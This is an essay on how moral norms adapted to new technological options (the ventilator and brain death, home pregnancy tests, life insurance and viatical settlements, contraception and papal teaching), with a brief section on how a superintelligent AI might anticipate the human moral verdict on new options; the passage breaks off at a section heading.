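# How human moral judgment adapted to technologies that created new options

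## What happens to moral rules when a technology creates a new option

Philosophers of technology call changes in moral beliefs, norms or concepts "technomoral change" when a technology helps to cause them. Their most familiar example is the mechanical ventilator, a machine that pumps air into a patient's lungs. It came into use in the early 1950s, and hospitals soon had a new kind of patient. These patients' brains had stopped functioning, and recordings of their brains' electrical activity (electroencephalograms, or EEGs) were flat. Their skin was warm, and their hearts kept beating because the machine kept supplying oxygen.

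Before the ventilator, doctors and families could use a simple rule: a person whose heart has stopped for good is dead, and anyone else is alive. The rule worked because breathing, heartbeat and brain function normally fail within minutes of one another, so checking the pulse in effect checked all three. A ventilator can keep a patient's lungs and heart working after the brain has stopped functioning. Taken literally, the rule still classes this patient as alive, but it is little help to a doctor deciding whether she may switch off the machine. If she does, the heart will stop, and the patient will then be dead by the rule because of the decision she wanted guidance on.

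*Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, 2022) quotes the neurologist C. Miller Fisher on the comatose patients of 1955: "we had no language to describe them." In 1957 anesthesiologists turned to Pope Pius XII, who left the definition of death to doctors. Two American newspapers interpreted his statement in opposite ways. One took it to mean that doctors had the right to do everything possible to keep such a patient alive, and the other that they were free to withdraw the artificial means of doing so.

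Keeping a body in this condition was a *new option*, something people can now choose to do that was impossible or out of reach when their moral rules formed. A society's judgment on such an option is its *moral verdict*, which has three levels: public opinion, law, and what people do. These levels can disagree. A practice can spread while officials are still trying to stop it, and the law can permit something for years before the public stops disapproving of it. *Moral uncertainty* means not knowing which moral judgment is right, even when the facts are known. Fisher's colleagues could feel the pulse and read the EEG, but they still did not know how they ought to treat the patient.

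### How a technology reaches moral beliefs

In 2023 John Danaher and Henrik Sætra, who both write on the ethics of technology, listed six mechanisms by which technology changes morality, sorted into three groups. In *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025) call this list the most comprehensive so far, though they aim to amend it.

- **Decisions.** A technology adds or removes options, as the ventilator did, or it changes what a choice costs. Reliable contraception made sex less risky without making it newly possible.
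- **Relations.** A technology puts people in touch with new partners, changes what they expect of one another, or shifts power between them. Once everyone carries a smartphone, a colleague who could answer a message at night may come to feel that he should.
- **Perceptions.** A technology supplies new information, images or metaphors. An ultrasound scan shows expecting parents a fetus that they could previously only imagine, and it can lead them to think of it as a child, or as a patient, months before birth.

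Hopster and colleagues accept these mechanisms but add a step between the machine and the moral change, in which people settle on a concept for the new situation. The ventilator could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had failed, but that did not settle whether a surgeon may take the heart. People needed a concept for the patient's condition, and the one that prevailed was brain death, for which a Harvard committee proposed criteria in 1968. Under it, doctors could disconnect the patient and surgeons could remove organs. If doctors had described the same patients, on the same ventilators, as dying, they might still have felt free to turn off the machine, but a surgeon who removed the heart first would have been killing someone.

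For this reason Hopster and colleagues treat concepts as "second-order mediators" rather than as a fourth group beside decisions, relations and perceptions. Concepts transmit the effects of changes in those three. Their other example is reproductive autonomy, which became more important in the 1990s as fertility clinics offered more ways to have a child. Advocates presented it as a moral right, so anyone who wanted to forbid a new technique had to argue against a right.

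It is less clear how much moral change depends on concepts. Hopster and colleagues set out a weak thesis (concepts often mediate moral change), a moderate one (they always do) and a strong one (every moral change requires a new or altered concept). They find the moderate thesis plausible but do not try to prove any of the three. On the weak thesis, the habit of answering smartphone messages quickly can count as a moral change in its own right, while on the moderate thesis it counts only when people start to speak of a duty to reply. The moderate thesis is therefore partly a matter of definition, because it excludes in advance the purely behavioural changes that might have counted against it. The weak thesis is enough to interpret the history of these cases, and the ventilator supports it well.

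Concepts can also prevent moral change. Someone who applies the concept of a moral agent only to humans can encounter a talking robot without revising their moral views. Hopster and colleagues suggest that legal and political institutions may similarly enable some moral changes and block others, but they only sketch this idea.

In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on socially disruptive technologies, van de Poel, Hopster and colleagues (2023) distinguish two ways old concepts can fail. In a conceptual gap, no existing concept fits, while in a conceptual overlap, two conflicting concepts seem to. Their example of a gap is the humanoid robot. People feel upset when someone kicks one, yet "person" is a poor fit for a manufactured object whose designers are responsible for how it behaves. The ventilator patient looks more like an overlap, because a flat EEG fits the concept of death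 and a heartbeat fits the concept of life. In *Do New Technologies Change Our Moral Norms?*, Hillenbrink and Löhr (2026) list autonomous weapons and gene editing alongside the ventilator because they strain the concepts of responsibility and health.

### The home pregnancy test

Few people ever have to make a decision about a ventilator, while the home pregnancy test affected far more. The dispute over the test was also quieter and is now largely forgotten. These differences make it a useful check on theories built around brain death.

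For most of history a woman inferred a pregnancy from her own body. *A Woman's Right to Know* (Olszynko-Gryn, 2023) explains that even a swelling abdomen and fetal movements only suggested one. A laboratory test became available in 1927, when Selmar Aschheim and Bernhard Zondek described how to inject a woman's urine into an immature mouse or rat and look for signs that the animal was in heat. *Thin Blue Line*, a history of the test by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), traces the later methods. By 1970 there was a two-hour kit that needed no live animal, but it required a centrifuge or filter paper, and its packaging showed a man in a laboratory coat. (Nickel and colleagues write that doctors used a blood test before the home kit, but most of the earlier tests in the NIH history used urine.) Childbirth books had been telling women since the 1930s to let a doctor confirm a pregnancy.

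So the new option was narrow. Women could already find out early whether they were pregnant, but they could not easily do so alone.

Marginal Revolution's *Could Women Be Trusted With Their Own Pregnancy Tests?* (2016), a blog post quoting the New York Times, recounts that the US Public Health Service opposed a New York firm that tried to sell pregnancy test kits by mail in 1971. Two years later, a New Jersey drugstore began testing customers with kits it had bought, and the state medical examiner questioned whether this was legal. Some regulators expected the main users to be "frightened 13-year-olds". WBUR (2016), a Boston radio station, lists other fears of the period: that unmarried teenagers would jump off bridges, that women would neglect prenatal care or be too anxious to follow the instructions, and that doctors would lose authority.

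The doctors had some reason to worry about accuracy. The kit sold in American drugstores as e.p.t cost $10, took two hours, and contained a test tube, sheep red blood cells and an angled mirror. According to a 1978 magazine report cited in the NIH history, it was 97% accurate for positive results but only 80% for negative ones. A woman who wrongly believed she was not pregnant might well put off seeing a doctor. But the New Jersey drugstore used technology similar to that in medical clinics and let women ask for the result themselves, so accuracy cannot have been the whole objection.

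The three levels of the verdict then changed at different speeds. The kit won federal approval in 1976, according to Time magazine. That year a practitioner wrote to the *American Journal of Public Health* to demand legislation limiting "such potentially dangerous kits", while several articles in the journal argued that a reliable home test would be good for public health. By March 1978 the manufacturer was advertising "a private little revolution", in text reproduced on the Office of NIH History's *Popular Culture* page. Nickel and colleagues, drawing on the historian Sarah Leavitt, report that health officials, advice books and women's magazines linked the test with promiscuity, and that many women travelled to another town to buy it. The stigma faded as the movement for reproductive rights gained ground. By 2016, WBUR reported, eight in ten women learned of a pregnancy from a test bought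 at a pharmacy. The history site Nursing Clio (2019) says the test further weakened a paternalistic medical culture and gave women with an unwanted pregnancy more time to arrange an abortion.

### Who is uncertain, about what, and when

An older theory, which Nickel and colleagues try to improve, describes this process as a change of routine. On this theory, morality is mostly habit, and when a technology disrupts a habit, people argue and a new habit forms. Nickel and colleagues have three worries about it. First, people sometimes change routines with little trouble, as when someone moves from the country to the city. Second, a technology can cause alarm before anyone has used it, when no routine has changed. Third, a new routine may form alongside the old one without replacing it, as happened when wearers of Google Glass, glasses with a built-in camera, developed their own sense of privacy.

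They argue that the disruptive cases stand out for their moral uncertainty and for what they call moral inquiry, the shared search for values and concepts that would resolve that uncertainty. The uncertainty is itself part of the disruption. It is unpleasant, and it is risky for the person who has it, because she may propose a new way of understanding her situation and find that nobody accepts it. They contrast this with the software that carmakers used to cheat emissions tests. That innovation also led to repeated power struggles, but people were indignant about it, not unsure, because existing rules against cheating covered it.

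Nickel and colleagues also think that philosophers have defined moral uncertainty too narrowly. On one definition, a person is morally uncertain when rival moral theories recommend different actions and she does not know which theory is correct. Nobody in the three cases they study (the pregnancy test, the contraceptive pill and brain death) reasoned like that. A broader definition covers any doubt about what to do that remains once the facts are settled. They reject this as well, because "dead" is both a description and a moral category, so people who disagree about whether a patient is dead have not yet settled the facts. The objection is good if "this patient is dead" counts as a fact, but weaker if the facts are only the pulse and the EEG trace, which both sides could read. In that case, the broader definition survives.

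Nickel and colleagues' most useful idea is probably *differential disruption*, meaning that the same technology raises different questions for different people, depending on who controls it, who has the expertise to use it, and how each group relates to it. With the pregnancy test, a woman had to decide whether to buy one, what to do about the result and whom to tell. Most of the early users whose recollections the NIH gathered took the test alone and reached a decision before telling anyone. Doctors and laboratory staff asked who had the authority to establish a pregnancy. Nickel and colleagues observe that people further from the technology tend to take fixed positions on a few large issues, which they do not count as inquiry because such people are no longer trying to find anything out.

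There is little evidence for the users' side. It consists largely of those recollections, which concern the 1980s and 1990s, and some of them show little moral uncertainty. One man remembers his wife handing him the test wrapped in a bow, and sniffing it because he didn't know what it was. He was puzzled by the object rather than by a moral question. The woman who wrote of her anxiety at not knowing "whether I wanted to be pregnant or not" offers better evidence, though the pregnancy troubled her and the test brought relief.

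The claim about timing also fits the pregnancy test only loosely. Nickel and colleagues find that recorded uncertainty begins well after a technology's public introduction, by up to several years, and eventually ends even where public controversy continues. It may end, they propose, because people have answered the question for themselves or because politics has displaced it. But American officials and laboratory staff objected to the test before it was widely on sale. These objectors may have been defending a position and never uncertain, but then the theory does not cover much of the best-documented resistance. Nickel and colleagues acknowledge that their cases come from a narrow range of periods and subjects. They suggest that social media may disrupt morality differently, by splitting people into groups that no longer search for an answer together.

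### The question for AI

A superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, could create options on which no human has a settled view. If its builders meant it to serve human values, it would need either to predict people's moral verdict or to wait for it. Looking up what people already believe might not be enough because, as Swierstra points out in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, emerging technologies can destabilize the norms and values people need to judge them. Extrapolated volition is a proposal for predicting the verdict, in which an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Waiting can delay access to the new option, as it did for American women, who waited about seven years between the first attempt to sell them a pregnancy test by mail and its general sale in drugstores. An AI asked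 in 1971 to predict the verdict on that test would first have needed to know whether to predict the Public Health Service's verdict or the customers', and whether to look for it in opinion, in law or in what women went on to do.

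## Life insurance and the price of a human life, 1760s to 2000s

A life insurance policy is a contract under which a company pays an agreed sum when a named person dies, in return for regular premiums. It required only records of how many people die at each age and a company willing to rely on them, not a new machine. But it let people do something their rules about death had not covered. A man could arrange for his widow to receive money when he died, and a stranger who suspected he was ill could try to insure the man's life and collect the money himself.

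Critics had two objections to life insurance, which fared differently. One was that a policy is a bet on a death, and that whoever stands to win may come to want the death, or cause it. The other was that it puts a price on human life, which should not have one.

The objection to pricing human life goes back to Roman jurists, who held that a free person's life cannot be valued in money. According to the sociologist Viviana Zelizer's *Human Values and the Market* (1978), this tradition survived in many countries, especially France, where jurists reasoned that only things in commerce can be the subject of a contract. They therefore forbade life insurance and contracts about future inheritances, which left the will as the only respectable way to dispose of property after death. The bans protected the standing of free people rather than human life as such, since European countries that banned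 life insurance still allowed, in principle, the insurance of slaves, because the law already gave a slave a price.

### Insurable interest

Britain allowed life insurance but banned using it to gamble. Parliament had passed the Marine Insurance Act 1745 to stop people with no stake in a ship or its cargo from placing bets disguised as insurance. It extended the idea to lives in the *Life Assurance Act 1774*, to stop what the preamble calls "a mischievous kind of gaming". Under the Act a policy is void if the person it benefits has no interest in the life insured, so a stranger who insured a merchant's life after hearing he was ill could collect nothing. The policy must also name the person it benefits, who can recover no more than the value of the interest. A lender to whom the merchant owed £100, for example, could insure his life but collect only £100 when he died.

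This requirement, now called *insurable interest*, separates the accepted use of life insurance from the condemned one by whether the beneficiary loses something when the insured person dies. A payout compensates a beneficiary who already had a reason to want that person alive, but is a prize for anyone else. The Act does not define an interest, and a wife could insure a husband she hated if he supported her generously. It also does not address the objection to pricing a life. If anything, its cap makes that problem worse, since a court may have to work out in pounds what one person's life was worth to another.

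The fear of murder had some basis. In the five months before May 1952, an Alabama woman named Earle Dennison insured the life of her two-year-old niece by marriage with three companies, for a total of $6,500. She took out the last policy eight days before she killed the child. The girl's father sued the insurers for negligence, and the state's supreme court upheld an award of $75,000 against them. The ruling gave American insurers a financial reason to ask who was buying a policy and why.

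### Why Americans refused to buy, and then bought

The law was hardly an obstacle to life insurance in the United States. State legislatures readily granted privileges to new companies, and according to Reason's *When Buying Life Insurance Was Deemed Immoral*, the Pennsylvania House declared in 1811 that the product would benefit "many descriptions of citizens". Swisher (2015) notes that American courts have long treated life insurance as a legitimate way to spread the risk of an early death. But the public did not want it. The first American schemes, in the late eighteenth century, served the widows and orphans of poorly paid Presbyterian and Episcopal ministers. Several companies tried to sell to everyone else in the first decades of the nineteenth century, and many closed or moved into other business. Sales grew quickly only after 1840, and by the 1870s the industry was secure.

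Zelizer tried to explain both the failure and the reversal. She worked from insurers' booklets and journals, agents' manuals and memoirs, general magazines, advice books for widows, government documents and pamphlets by opponents. She found that some clergymen preached that insurance competed with God in the care of widows and orphans. Mennonite churches expelled members who insured themselves. Many people believed that a policy would hasten the death it covered, and insurers had to print assurances that it would not. Savers used to building up money slowly saw a widow's sudden payout as something like a lottery win. Wives, who stood to benefit most, were among the most stubborn opponents. In a list of their objections that the insurer Equitable printed in 1867, one wife felt every cent would seem the price of her husband's life.

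Insurance historians had preferred economic explanations, and each accounts for part of the record. Zelizer rejects the most obvious one, that early insurers lacked the mortality tables to price policies properly, because actuaries already knew enough to set adequate premiums. No American life insurer failed before the 1850s, and the companies that succeeded after 1840 offered much the same policies and terms as those that had not succeeded.

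Urbanization better explains why life insurance grew when it did. A farmer's widow usually inherited land she could live on, while a New York clerk's widow lost the family's whole income when he died. The share of Americans living in towns doubled between 1840 and 1860, which fits the timing. But urbanization does not explain why townspeople with spare money had for decades put it into savings banks and insured their houses and ships, but not their lives. The poverty of widows was also not a new problem in 1840, since legislators had encouraged the first life insurance companies in the hope of relieving it.

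Salesmanship, the explanation that the historian J. Owen Stalson favoured, fits the timing most closely. The early companies placed small advertisements and waited for customers. In the 1840s new firms sent thousands of agents to call on people at home and at work, and sales rose. Zelizer accepts that the agents were indispensable but asks why life insurance needed them when fire and marine insurance sold with little help from agents. Later attempts to sell life insurance without agents went badly. Savings banks offered good, cheap policies from 1907 but never sold many, and Sears Roebuck, which sold a wide range of goods by catalogue, failed with life insurance in the 1930s.

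Zelizer argued that the life insurance policy acquired a new meaning. From the 1830s to the 1870s, insurers avoided the language of investment and presented the policy as a gift through which a father could keep caring for his children after he died. Before the Civil War, Americans had thought of a good death as a pious one. Increasingly, a man also had to provide for his family to die well, however strong his faith. Henry Ward Beecher, a celebrated preacher, observed in 1870 that people used to ask whether a Christian might insure his life, and now asked whether he could be excused for not doing so. In the 1880s another preacher, T. DeWitt Talmage, told his congregation that it was mean to go to heaven while one's wife and children went to the poorhouse. In *Morals and Markets* (1979), the book that followed her article, Zelizer concluded that religion had given way to capitalism but had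 forced it to "disguise its materialist mission in spiritual garb".

This account explains why anyone trying to sell life insurance needed to talk like a missionary, but it explains the timing of the boom less well. Zelizer dates the wider acceptance of financial risk and speculation to the years after 1870, when the boom was already a generation old. The religious language began in the 1830s and was still in use at the end of the century, so it does not explain why the boom came in the 1840s as well as the arrival of the agents does.

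The evidence is also missing for the period that matters most to the argument, before sales began to rise. The earliest objection quoted in Zelizer's article dates from 1843, after the rise had begun, and many of the others date from the 1850s to 1870. We know most of them through the insurance industry. Reason attributes to "a typical critic" the complaint that insurance meant "turning a very solemn thing into a mere commercial transaction", but Zelizer's reference is to a pamphlet that Beecher wrote for Equitable in 1870, presumably raising the objection in order to answer it. Insurers would hardly have spent money on rebutting objections that nobody made, but these sources are better evidence that people held the objections during the boom than that the objections caused the slump before it. Reason confidently rejects mere procrastination as the cause of the slump. Zelizer herself notes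 that most people also put off making a will until they are close to death. She traces this to a superstitious fear, but plain reluctance to think about dying would have led to the same low sales.

The most plausible reading combines the explanations. City wages created a need for life insurance, agents persuaded families to buy it, and its new meaning gave those agents an argument that churchgoing families could accept. For some decades, many Americans bought policies while others continued to call them blood money.

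### Buying the policies of the dying

The old objections returned in the 1990s, when investors began to buy life insurance policies from terminally ill people. In these *viatical settlements*, the seller receives a lump sum, and the buyer takes over the premiums and collects the full benefit when the seller dies. The sooner the seller dies, the larger the buyer's profit. This appears to be exactly what Parliament had outlawed in 1774.

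American law allowed people to sell their life insurance policies because of a 1911 Supreme Court case, *Grigsby v. Russell*, in which a sick man had sold his policy to his doctor to pay for surgery. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes agreed that a policy taken out by a stranger gives its owner "a sinister counter interest" in the death. But he thought it was different when the insured man himself chose to sell a valid policy to someone he was "not afraid to trust". The sociologist Sarah Quinn (2006), in *The Inversion of Morals in Markets*, points out that such trust is plausible between a patient and his doctor but much less so between a patient and a company he has never dealt with. This difference hardly mattered for nearly eighty years, since no company specialized in the trade until 1989.

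The AIDS epidemic created the market in dying people's life insurance policies. Many of the men who were dying had life insurance through their jobs but no wife or children who depended on the payout, so selling a policy did not seem to deprive a family. They were also desperate for money. Quinn read 247 articles from five newspapers published up to 2005 and interviewed ten leading figures in and around the trade. She kept meeting the word "ghoulish". In the mid-1990s new drugs began to keep people with HIV alive, and some investors complained. "I've never felt like anybody wanted me dead before," said Kendall Morrison, a New Yorker with AIDS who had sold his policies to an investor in 1993. Five years later the investor was threatening to sue the broker because Morrison had not died.

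The industry's defenders answered much as the first life insurers had, by describing a good death, now one free of debt and with money for medicine, a last trip or a new terrace. The industry's name comes from *viaticum*, the communion given to the dying. One man sold a $250,000 policy for $100,000 to clear his debts before he died, and his widow told a reporter that he had been "able to die with dignity". Quinn observes that this reverses the duty on which life insurance had built its reputation, because the money now went to the dying person instead of the family. She adds that nobody in the trade asked whether dying needed to cost so much.

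As AIDS patients lived longer, the trade moved to the policies of wealthy people over 65 and was renamed *life settlements*. Companies now pooled many policies and sold shares in the pool, so that no investor was waiting for a particular person to die. "There are no ghouls in business today," one businessman told Quinn. Dealers in viatical settlements had justified the trade by the sellers' need, while dealers in life settlements justified it by the sellers' lack of need, which suggests that people were fitting their arguments to whatever they had to sell. Pooling did make a real difference, though, because an investor with a small share in hundreds of policies has little reason to telephone the sellers and ask about their health.

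In the published version of the study, *The Transformation of Morals in Markets* (2008), Quinn sorts the attitudes she found into revulsion at a violation of the sacred, approval of the comfort that the money buys, and acceptance of the trade as ordinary finance. She does not claim that the third attitude prevailed. Eight of her ten interviewees had a background in insurance, and neither they nor the newspapers are a representative sample of public opinion. The trade did grow; by industry estimates, the policies sold in 2002 carried death benefits of $2 billion, and those sold in 2004 about $10 billion. Fortune's *The big ugly business of death* (2011) gives $12 billion for 2008. The objection persisted, and the Levy Economics Institute's *Banks Running Wild* attacked pooled settlements as a way to "gamble on the death of human beings".

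Legislators meanwhile redrew the line drawn in 1774 between insurance and wagering. Some investors had stopped waiting for unwanted policies and were persuading elderly people to take out new ones to sell. Ohio's statute, reproduced in *Spin-Life Insurance Policies* (Alt 2009), extends to trusts set up "to give the appearance of insurable interest" and refers to a "prohibition against wagering on life". A person may therefore sell a policy that began as real insurance, but investors may not arrange a new policy in order to own it.

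### Which of the old values survived

Life insurance became respectable without requiring people who opposed gambling on lives to change their minds. They got a rule against such gambling, and American states were still extending it more than two centuries later. In this respect, the case suggests that a society that accepts something it once condemned may have changed the practice rather than its moral judgment.

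The conviction that a life has no price survived less well. In the 1850s an insurer could still write that life was sacred and beyond valuation. In 1924 a speaker at the industry's national convention looked forward to managing the economic value of human life as scientifically as property, and six years later two statisticians published estimates of what a man was worth in money at each age. A Mennonite elder of 1850 would have felt that his warning had come true. But the change had limits. When companies began insuring small children in the 1870s, state legislators tried at least seventy times to forbid it, and American law still treats a transplanted organ as a gift, as Rubenstein (2019) explains. The Hedgehog Review (2012) draws on Zelizer's work to argue that people can put a price on something and set it apart from the market at the same time. The provident father's policy is a fair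 example, since his family received money and understood it as his care for them.

An observer in 1820 would have found the insurable-interest rule easier to foresee than the rest of this change, because Parliament had already worked it out for ships. The rest was harder to foresee, even though the values involved were already familiar. Talmage took his text from St Paul's warning against the man who fails to provide for his own household, which had been available to every minister who preached against insurance. Americans already believed both that a life must not be traded and that a father must provide, but the observer could not have told from those beliefs which one a family would think of when an agent offered them a policy.

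## Contraception from condemnation to ordinary use, 1870s to 2020s

Americans started buying life insurance without any authority's permission, but legislators, judges, bishops and a pope all ruled on contraception. Most gave reasons, so we can compare their rulings with what couples were doing at the time.

In 1873 the US Congress passed the Comstock Act. The act, named after the anti-vice campaigner Anthony Comstock, made it a crime to mail obscene material or any article meant to prevent conception. Many states added laws of their own, and in 1879 Connecticut banned even married couples from using contraceptives.

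### The Anglican bishops change their minds

The bishops of the Anglican Communion, the worldwide group of churches descended from the Church of England, meet about every ten years at the Lambeth Conference. In 1908 they called on Christians to reject all artificial means of limiting a family as "demoralising to character and hostile to national welfare," and thanked the doctors who had spoken against the practice (Anglican Communion Office, *Resolutions Archive from 1908*, 2005).

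In 1920 the bishops condemned contraception again, with fuller reasons. They warned of physical, moral and religious dangers and of evils that threatened "the race". They said that marriage existed primarily to produce children and that married people should also practise self-control. Their report, quoted in the 1930 article *The Lambeth Report*, acknowledged that many sincere people thought the question a medical, financial and social one, but rejected that view. Henson (1920), a bishop who disagreed, wrote in his diary entry *Fri 6 August 1920* that he had refused to brand as "unnatural" the methods that modern science provided. He also complained that the conference was avoiding the real problem, because he thought nobody doubted that contraceptives were legitimate in abnormal cases and the dispute was about normal ones.

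Ten years later the conference allowed an exception. Resolution 15, in the Anglican Communion Office's *Resolutions Archive from 1930* (2005), still named abstinence as the "primary and obvious" method, but a couple could use other methods if they felt a clear moral obligation to limit their family and had a morally sound reason not to abstain. The bishops condemned contraception for reasons of selfishness, luxury or convenience, and asked governments to restrict the sale of contraceptives. They passed the resolution by 193 votes to 67. According to an EBSCO reference article, another 46 abstained, and no Christian body had publicly supported contraception before.

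In 1930 the Anglican bishops repeated that marriage was primarily for having children, but they added that sex between husband and wife "has a value of its own" because it strengthens their love. By that reasoning, a couple who could not responsibly have another child would lose something by abstaining.

Archbishop Averill told a New Zealand newspaper that the bishops intended the exception only for women whom a birth might kill, and that a doctor would have to certify the danger (*Lambeth Conference*). He admitted that the resolution included neither condition. The Spectator (1930) called it a "halting compromise".

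Charles Gore, a former Bishop of Oxford, was harsher and, on this point, more perceptive in *Lambeth on Contraceptives* (1930). He predicted that the permission would be the only part of the resolutions with much effect. People who used contraceptives for convenience already ignored the clergy, he argued, and conscientious couples would each conclude that theirs was a hard case. He also thought the request for restrictions on sale was hopeless, since no government would restrict a product that the bishops called necessary for some couples in every social class. In 1958 the Lambeth Conference left the number and spacing of children to parents' consciences, much as he had feared. Gore also expected doctors to turn against contraception and the English to panic about falling births within a generation, but he was wrong about the doctors.

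### American opinion, the pill and the courts

For more than thirty years, US federal law on contraception was stricter than public opinion. Gallup polls in the second half of the 1930s found clear majorities of Americans in favour of legalizing the distribution of birth control information. A federal appeals court weakened the Comstock Act in 1936 by allowing doctors to import contraceptives for their patients, but Congress did not remove contraception from the Act until 1971.

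The contraceptives of the time were poor. Gore cites a trial at a Cambridge clinic in which 155 of 247 patients gave up the methods they had been taught because they found them ineffective, distressing or troublesome, and there were 78 unwanted pregnancies. In the 1950s the American campaigner Margaret Sanger and the philanthropist Katharine McCormick paid for research on a hormonal alternative, and in 1960 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first contraceptive pill. The pill therefore arrived after much of the argument over contraception within marriage had taken place. It gave women a reliable method they could use without a partner's cooperation. Japan did not approve the pill until 1999.

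The Supreme Court extended legal protection for contraception first to married couples and then to single people. In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), it struck down Connecticut's 1879 ban on contraception because enforcing it would intrude on the privacy of marriage. The ruling left open whether unmarried people had the same right. Massachusetts allowed married people to obtain contraceptives from a doctor or pharmacist but denied them to single people. In *Eisenstadt v. Baird* (1972), the Court overturned the conviction of William Baird, who had handed contraceptive foam to a young woman after a lecture in Boston. The justices held that the right to decide whether to have a child belongs to individuals, married or single.

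### The papal commission and *Humanae Vitae*

Pope Pius XI replied to the Anglicans on 31 December 1930 with *Casti Connubii*, an encyclical, or formal letter on church teaching. He held that a couple who deliberately deprive sex of its power to create life commit a grave sin. In 1951 his successor, Pius XII, allowed couples who had serious reasons for avoiding pregnancy to have sex only on infertile days. This practice, called the *rhythm method*, became central to the later argument.

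John XXIII set up a commission on birth control in 1963, and Paul VI enlarged it to include married couples, doctors and social scientists as well as theologians. In 1966 most of its members recommended change. *Pontifical Commission on Birth Control* (Fuchs, Sigmond and colleagues, 1966), which thirteen other theologians signed, set out the majority's case. It argued that the Church had already accepted separating sex from reproduction by allowing the rhythm method, since couples who use it choose to have sex and intentionally exclude its reproductive effect. The majority held that a selfish refusal to have children made contraception wrong, and that interfering with a bodily process was not wrong in itself because it is natural for human beings to bring nature under their control.

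From this they concluded that the morality of sex in marriage did not depend on "the direct fecundity of each and every particular act". A couple should be open to children over their marriage as a whole, but could use "decent and human means" to space or limit births. The majority presented this as a development of the tradition. Earlier churchmen had condemned contraception while fighting sects that thought procreation evil, and the majority held that they had been protecting the good of having children. Its reasons for now applying that value differently included lower infant mortality, the changed position of women, and the experience of couples for whom long abstinence was a heroic burden.

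Four theologians dissented. A member of the commission leaked both sides' papers, and the National Catholic Reporter, an American weekly, published them in April 1967 (its story is reprinted in Taylor and Grimaldi, 2024, *Read NCR's 1967 reveal of the papal birth control commission documents*). The dissenters conceded that they had no clear and compelling argument from reason alone, and wrote that the commission would not have been needed if they had. They relied mainly on the Church's authority. They argued that popes had imposed this burden on Catholics in the name of Christ, and that if the popes had been wrong, the Holy Spirit must have been assisting the Protestant churches in 1930. Catholics would then have reason to doubt the Church's other moral teaching. The dissenters also argued that the case for contraception would justify sterilization and sex outside marriage.

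The majority replied that church teachers had made mistakes before. Theologians had once held that married sex was sinful unless the couple intended to conceive or one spouse was providing a sexual outlet for the other, and no one believed this any longer. One doctor said the debates had convinced him more of the danger of "irreformable statements" than of the evil of contraception. The bishops on the commission also favoured change. *Humanae Vitae*, an account by Catholics for Choice, which opposes the ban, gives their vote as nine to three with three abstentions.

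In *Humanae Vitae*, Paul VI (1968) declined to follow the commission, on the grounds that its members had not fully agreed and that some of their criteria departed from what the Church had constantly taught. He restated the doctrine that sex in marriage unites the couple and is capable of creating life, and that God has joined these two meanings so that people may not separate them. Every act must therefore keep its relation to procreation, and a couple cannot justify a contraceptive act by the fruitfulness of their marriage as a whole. He also ruled out temporary sterilization, a category that included the pill, but allowed treatments for disease that happened to cause infertility.

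In defending the rhythm method, Paul VI granted that a couple using it and a couple using contraceptives may both be determined to avoid a child, and for equally good reasons. But he argued that the first couple abstain and use a natural capacity, while the second obstruct a natural process. This argument is persuasive only to someone who already thinks the natural process has a moral authority of its own, which the majority had denied. The pill's chemistry hardly mattered to this dispute, and the commission's papers drew no moral distinction between chemical and mechanical methods.

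Catholic couples had begun to depart from the doctrine before the encyclical, which did not noticeably slow the trend. The demographers Charles Westoff and Larry Bumpass reported in 1973 that about 30% of married American Catholic women had used a method other than rhythm, against church teaching, in 1955, about half in 1965 and about two-thirds in 1970. Some national conferences of bishops dissented openly. An article from the period, *The Documents of the Papal Commission on Birth Control*, found that some Catholics treated the ruling as final, some accepted it but deplored the disciplining of clergy who did not, and some wanted it reversed.

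In 1970, a Catholic wife in Connecticut had a right to take the pill, protected by the Supreme Court. Most Americans approved of contraception and most Catholic wives used it, but the pope taught that it was wrong.

### What the pill did to neighbouring values

Contraception also reopened moral questions that its first defenders had not meant to raise. Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, treat the change in Western sexual morality as a possible "technomoral revolution", their term for a radical, society-wide change in morality that involves technology. They cite surveys in which the share of Americans who thought premarital sex "not wrong at all" rose from 29% in the early 1970s to 55% in the 2010s. They add that separating sex from reproduction weakened the argument that homosexual relations are wrong because they cannot produce children.

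Unmarried women's use of the pill caused more moral uncertainty than married women's did. Nickel and colleagues describe students and staff at a California university in the late 1960s who were unsure whether the campus health service should provide contraceptives. Some doctors objected that the pill was not a medical treatment, because healthy women took it for social reasons.

The pill was not the only cause. Hopster and colleagues also mention growing individualism and women's paid work, and note that historians date an earlier sexual revolution to the 1920s. In 1930 the Lambeth bishops were already complaining about unmarried people using contraceptives. Their resolution shows that ideas about the purpose of marriage had also begun to change before the pill. The Catholic Church moved some way in the same direction, though it kept its ban. According to an encyclopedia entry on *Humanae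 Vitae*, the bishops at the Second Vatican Council (1962 to 1965) stopped calling procreation the "primary end" of marriage and the couple's union the "secondary end".

The best-known evidence on careers comes from *The Power of the Pill* (2002), by the economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz. They used differences between states rather than comparing women who took the pill with women who did not, since ambitious women may have been more likely to take it. Married women could get the pill soon after 1960, but in most states a single woman under 21 needed her parents' consent until legislators lowered the age of majority or courts and lawmakers gave minors more say over their medical care. States made these changes in different years, largely for reasons unrelated to contraception.

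Goldin and Katz proposed that access to the pill could matter in two ways. A woman could begin a long professional training without giving up sex or risking a pregnancy that would end her training. And if many women postponed marriage, a woman who waited until she had qualified would still find plenty of unmarried men. They estimated that early legal access made female college graduates about two percentage points less likely to marry before 23. The total change was much larger, from almost half of the graduates born in 1950 marrying before that age to fewer than 30% of those born in 1957. Women's share of first-year law students also rose, from 10% in 1970 to 36% in 1980. The evidence linking the pill to this rise is weaker than the evidence on marriage, because it depends more on comparing successive generations, and the women's movement and new laws against sex discrimination affected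 the same generations.

Later studies disagree. Martha Bailey's *More Power to the Pill* (2006) used a similar design and found that early access delayed first births and increased women's paid work. Caitlin Myers's *The Power of Abortion Policy* (2017) rechecked the state laws and accounted for access to abortion, which several states legalized in the same years. It found substantial effects of legal abortion, but little sign that the pill had changed when women married or had children. Myers accepts that trends in sexual behaviour fit the view that the pill fuelled the sexual revolution. The pill's effect on sexual norms therefore seems better established than its effect on careers.

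### Moral payoffs

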